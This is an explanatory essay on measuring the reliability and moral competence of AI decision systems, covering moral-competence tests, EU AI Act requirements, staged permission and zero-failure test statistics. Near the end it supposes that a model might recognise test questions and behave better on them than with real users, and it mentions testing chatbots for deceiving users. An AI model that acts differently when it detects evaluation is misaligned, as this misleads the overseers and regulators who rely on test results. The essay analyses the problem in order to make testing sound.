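The F1 score summarises a model's performance on a whole set of test cases, although Dorsch and Deroy describe it as another name for the model's confidence. Tool A would show 0.67 beside every report, which wouldn't help a worker decide which reports to doubt. Dorsch and Deroy also mention the probabilities that many models calculate, which vary from case to case. But the Allegheny score already reflects such a probability, so showing it again would add little. A useful second score would have to show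 how uncertain the first one is, for example because a family's records are incomplete.

They cite experiments by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy as evidence that such scores also make decisions more accurate, but the paper's conclusion, described earlier, was more cautious.

### Testing for moral competence

When there are no outcomes to check, testers can examine what an AI's answers depend on. Haas and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed this in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, describes the paper through co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. The paper contrasts moral competence, in the sense explained earlier, with moral performance, which is only giving appropriate answers. Tests based only on answers face what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026)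 describes this as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

Their solution is to build questions with parts that testers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester could vary the promise to a friend in the same way. A competent chatbot should be much less ready to excuse breaking the promise if it was to drive the friend to hospital, but its answer should stay the same if the move was on a different street.

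Testers need to use both relevant and irrelevant swaps. A chatbot that never changed its verdict would pass every test with an irrelevant swap, and one that changed its verdict after any edit would pass every test with a relevant swap. If half the questions were of each kind, both chatbots would score 50%, so testers should report a separate score for each kind.

Haas and colleagues also want adversarial questions, which are designed to make a model fail. These should be new, because models have been trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, and hard to answer by guessing what the tester wants to hear. One example in the paper involves artificial insemination and a confusing set of family relationships, which a model might get wrong if it relied on a superficial resemblance to familiar cases. Adversarial tests alone wouldn't establish competence, because a model could pass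 many of them just by being cautious. Confirmatory tests check that a model does respond to a consideration that ought to change its answer.

According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, and is therefore important in deciding whether to deploy it. They also expect tests of competence to help establish public trust by showing how and why a model responds as it does. Their reasoning is plausible for unfamiliar cases. A chatbot that excuses a broken promise because the friend can easily find other help is more likely to handle the next promise well than one that reacts to the words "job interview".

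Dorsch and Deroy would probably reply that an amoral system can be very good at predicting which children are at risk. Both positions can be right, because researchers can check that prediction against an outcome, which they usually can't do with a moral verdict. Competence adds less where they can measure a good record directly.

Somebody still has to decide which considerations are relevant, so these tests have the same limits as any moral standard. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that norms vary across cultures, and suggest that developing culturally specific tests may require a global initiative. Such an initiative could also give people outside the AI companies a say in what counts as passing.

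May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but early attempts to measure parts of competence have given mixed impressions. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether eight models could pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Adding irrelevant details changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on what those features were, which the paper considers grounds for optimism. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* argues that AI agents lack the structural conditions they would need to meet before anyone decides which values they should have.

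Both results can be true, because noticing what matters is only the first step towards a good judgment. But a regulator who chose the first test might approve a model that would fail the second.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require measured performance from systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. The housing official's score would probably count as high-risk too, but a general chatbot discussing a promise usually wouldn't.

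The Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. They must also include its performance on particular groups, but only "when appropriate", according to *Article 13 transparency and provision of information to deployers*. A provider might therefore declare the 90% average in the earlier example and argue that it didn't have to report the 45% figure for new arrivals.

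Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy. Technical standards could make the requirement more specific, and the law presumes that a system meeting the official standards complies with the corresponding rules. But the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

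The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out a separate requirement for human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

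*Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for making providers responsible for this awareness, since both a system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause over-reliance. A housing department that gives officials two minutes per application could undo whatever the provider's instructions achieve.

Awareness may not be enough, because in the experiment with city photographs, people warned that the AI was overconfident rejected more of both its good and its bad advice. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override mistakes but doesn't set a share that they must catch. A department could measure the share the official catches by slipping applications with known errors into their normal work.

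These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The European Parliament's briefing gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Once the rules apply, providers will also have to monitor their systems after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring by 2 September 2027.

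### Permission by stages

A department could use test results to grant an AI permission in stages rather than simply allowing or forbidding it, because an AI might be good enough to advise an official but not to act alone. At first the AI would comment on housing applications after the official had ranked them. If it did well, it could draft decisions for the official to edit, and later decide routine applications itself. The tests for each stage should use the kind of housing application the AI would handle.

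The required accuracy should depend on what share of the AI's mistakes people catch. Suppose a department will accept wrong decisions caused by the AI in at most 1% of cases. If officials catch three-quarters of the AI's mistakes, the AI can make mistakes in up to 4% of cases. The catch rates in this table are invented, and the next part explains the number of test cases.

| What the AI does | Mistakes officials catch | Highest acceptable failure rate | Test cases needed, with no failures |
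|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | 75% | 4% | 75 |
| Drafts | 50% | 2% | 150 |
| Acts alone | 0% | 1% | 300 |

The department would have to measure what share of mistakes its own officials catch, since so many people in the experiments followed bad advice. If officials caught only 20% of the mistakes in drafts, the highest acceptable failure rate for drafting would be 1.25%, almost as strict as the limit for acting alone, because their review would remove so few mistakes.

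Participants in the study by Park and colleagues were more willing to consult an AI than to let it act, so people already seem to want something like these stages. But their caution didn't depend on test results, and a department couldn't use it to decide when to move an AI up or down a stage.

The department also needs a rule for withdrawing permission. It could have independent reviewers check 300 random decisions every few months and suspend the AI if they found eight or more mistakes. An AI with a true failure rate of 1% would be suspended by chance in only about 1% of checks. But if the failure rate tripled to 3%, one check would miss the change about a third of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real declines but also cause more false alarms. If the provider replaced the underlying model, the old results would no longer describe the system in use, so the AI should go back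 to an earlier stage until it passed again.

Companies can also withhold permission before anyone uses a model. For example, if tests show that a new chatbot deceives users more often than the company's standard allows, the company could postpone the release until a later version passes.

But that company would have set the standard, run the tests and made the decision itself. It could lower the standard if a delay became too expensive, and a competitor could choose a lower one from the start. A test for deception also doesn't measure moral judgment, so a model could pass it and still give poor moral advice.

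### How many cases a guarantee needs

A test record with no failures limits how often a system is likely to fail, though it can't prove that the system never fails. If there are no failures in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For a true failure rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so *np* is about 3 at the limit.

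| Independent cases, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Showing that an AI fails in under 1% of cases takes about 300 test cases. Showing that it fails in under 0.1% takes about 3,000, three times the number of dilemmas in *MOREBENCH*. Even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

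With one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate under 1% takes about 470 cases instead of 300. Requiring no failures can also reject good systems. An AI with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would get through 300 cases without a failure only about 22% of the time. A larger test that allowed a few failures would be less likely to reject it.

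Repeated attempts cause the opposite problem. An AI that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test. If a company tests ten versions with that failure rate on separate sets of cases and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Whoever grants permission needs to know about every attempt, which is a good reason for someone other than the company to keep the records.

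The cases must also be independent. Suppose testers write 30 dilemmas and reword each one ten times. If the AI handles all ten versions of each dilemma the same way, 300 successes count as only 30, and the limit is 10% instead of 1%. Rewording helps testers find inconsistency, but it doesn't replace new cases.

### When a clean record proves less

The first weakness in this guarantee is that some answers in the key may be disputed. If the key is wrong in 2% of cases, an AI that matches it in all 300 cases is wrong in about six. An AI that is always right would disagree with the key about six times and almost certainly fail the test.

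Testers could leave out the cases on which reviewers disagree, but the measured failure rate would then apply only to the remaining cases. Suppose reviewers disagree on a quarter of real housing applications. An AI proven to fail on less than 1% of the clear applications could still fail on every disputed one, for an overall failure rate of up to about 26%. The department could reasonably let the AI act on the clear cases and only advise on the rest, provided that someone could reliably tell the two apart beforehand.

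The mix of cases may also change after the test. Suppose an AI fails in 0.5% of ordinary applications and 20% of those missing an important fact. If 1% of applications are missing such a fact, the AI fails in about 0.7% of all applications. If a new online form raises that share to 10%, the overall failure rate rises to about 2.5%, although the AI hasn't changed. Testers can prepare by testing difficult kinds of case separately, but each kind then needs its own 300 cases to show a rate under 1%.

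A model might also behave better in a test than in ordinary use. The standard questions could have been in its training data, or it could detect the style of a test and give the answers that testers tend to want. If it detected that 270 of 300 cases were tests and behaved better on them, only the other 30 would be evidence of how it behaves with real users. The testers wouldn't know which 30 those were, so they would report an upper limit of 1% on its ordinary failure rate when the limit should be about 10%.

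The model could also recognise more test questions of the same kind, but new questions that look like ordinary requests would help, and so would checking random samples of the AI's real work after release. Reviewers of the housing score could examine the complete file behind each sampled decision. But when reviewing a chatbot's advice about a promise, they would usually have only one person's account of the conflict, so they could miss the same fact the chatbot missed.
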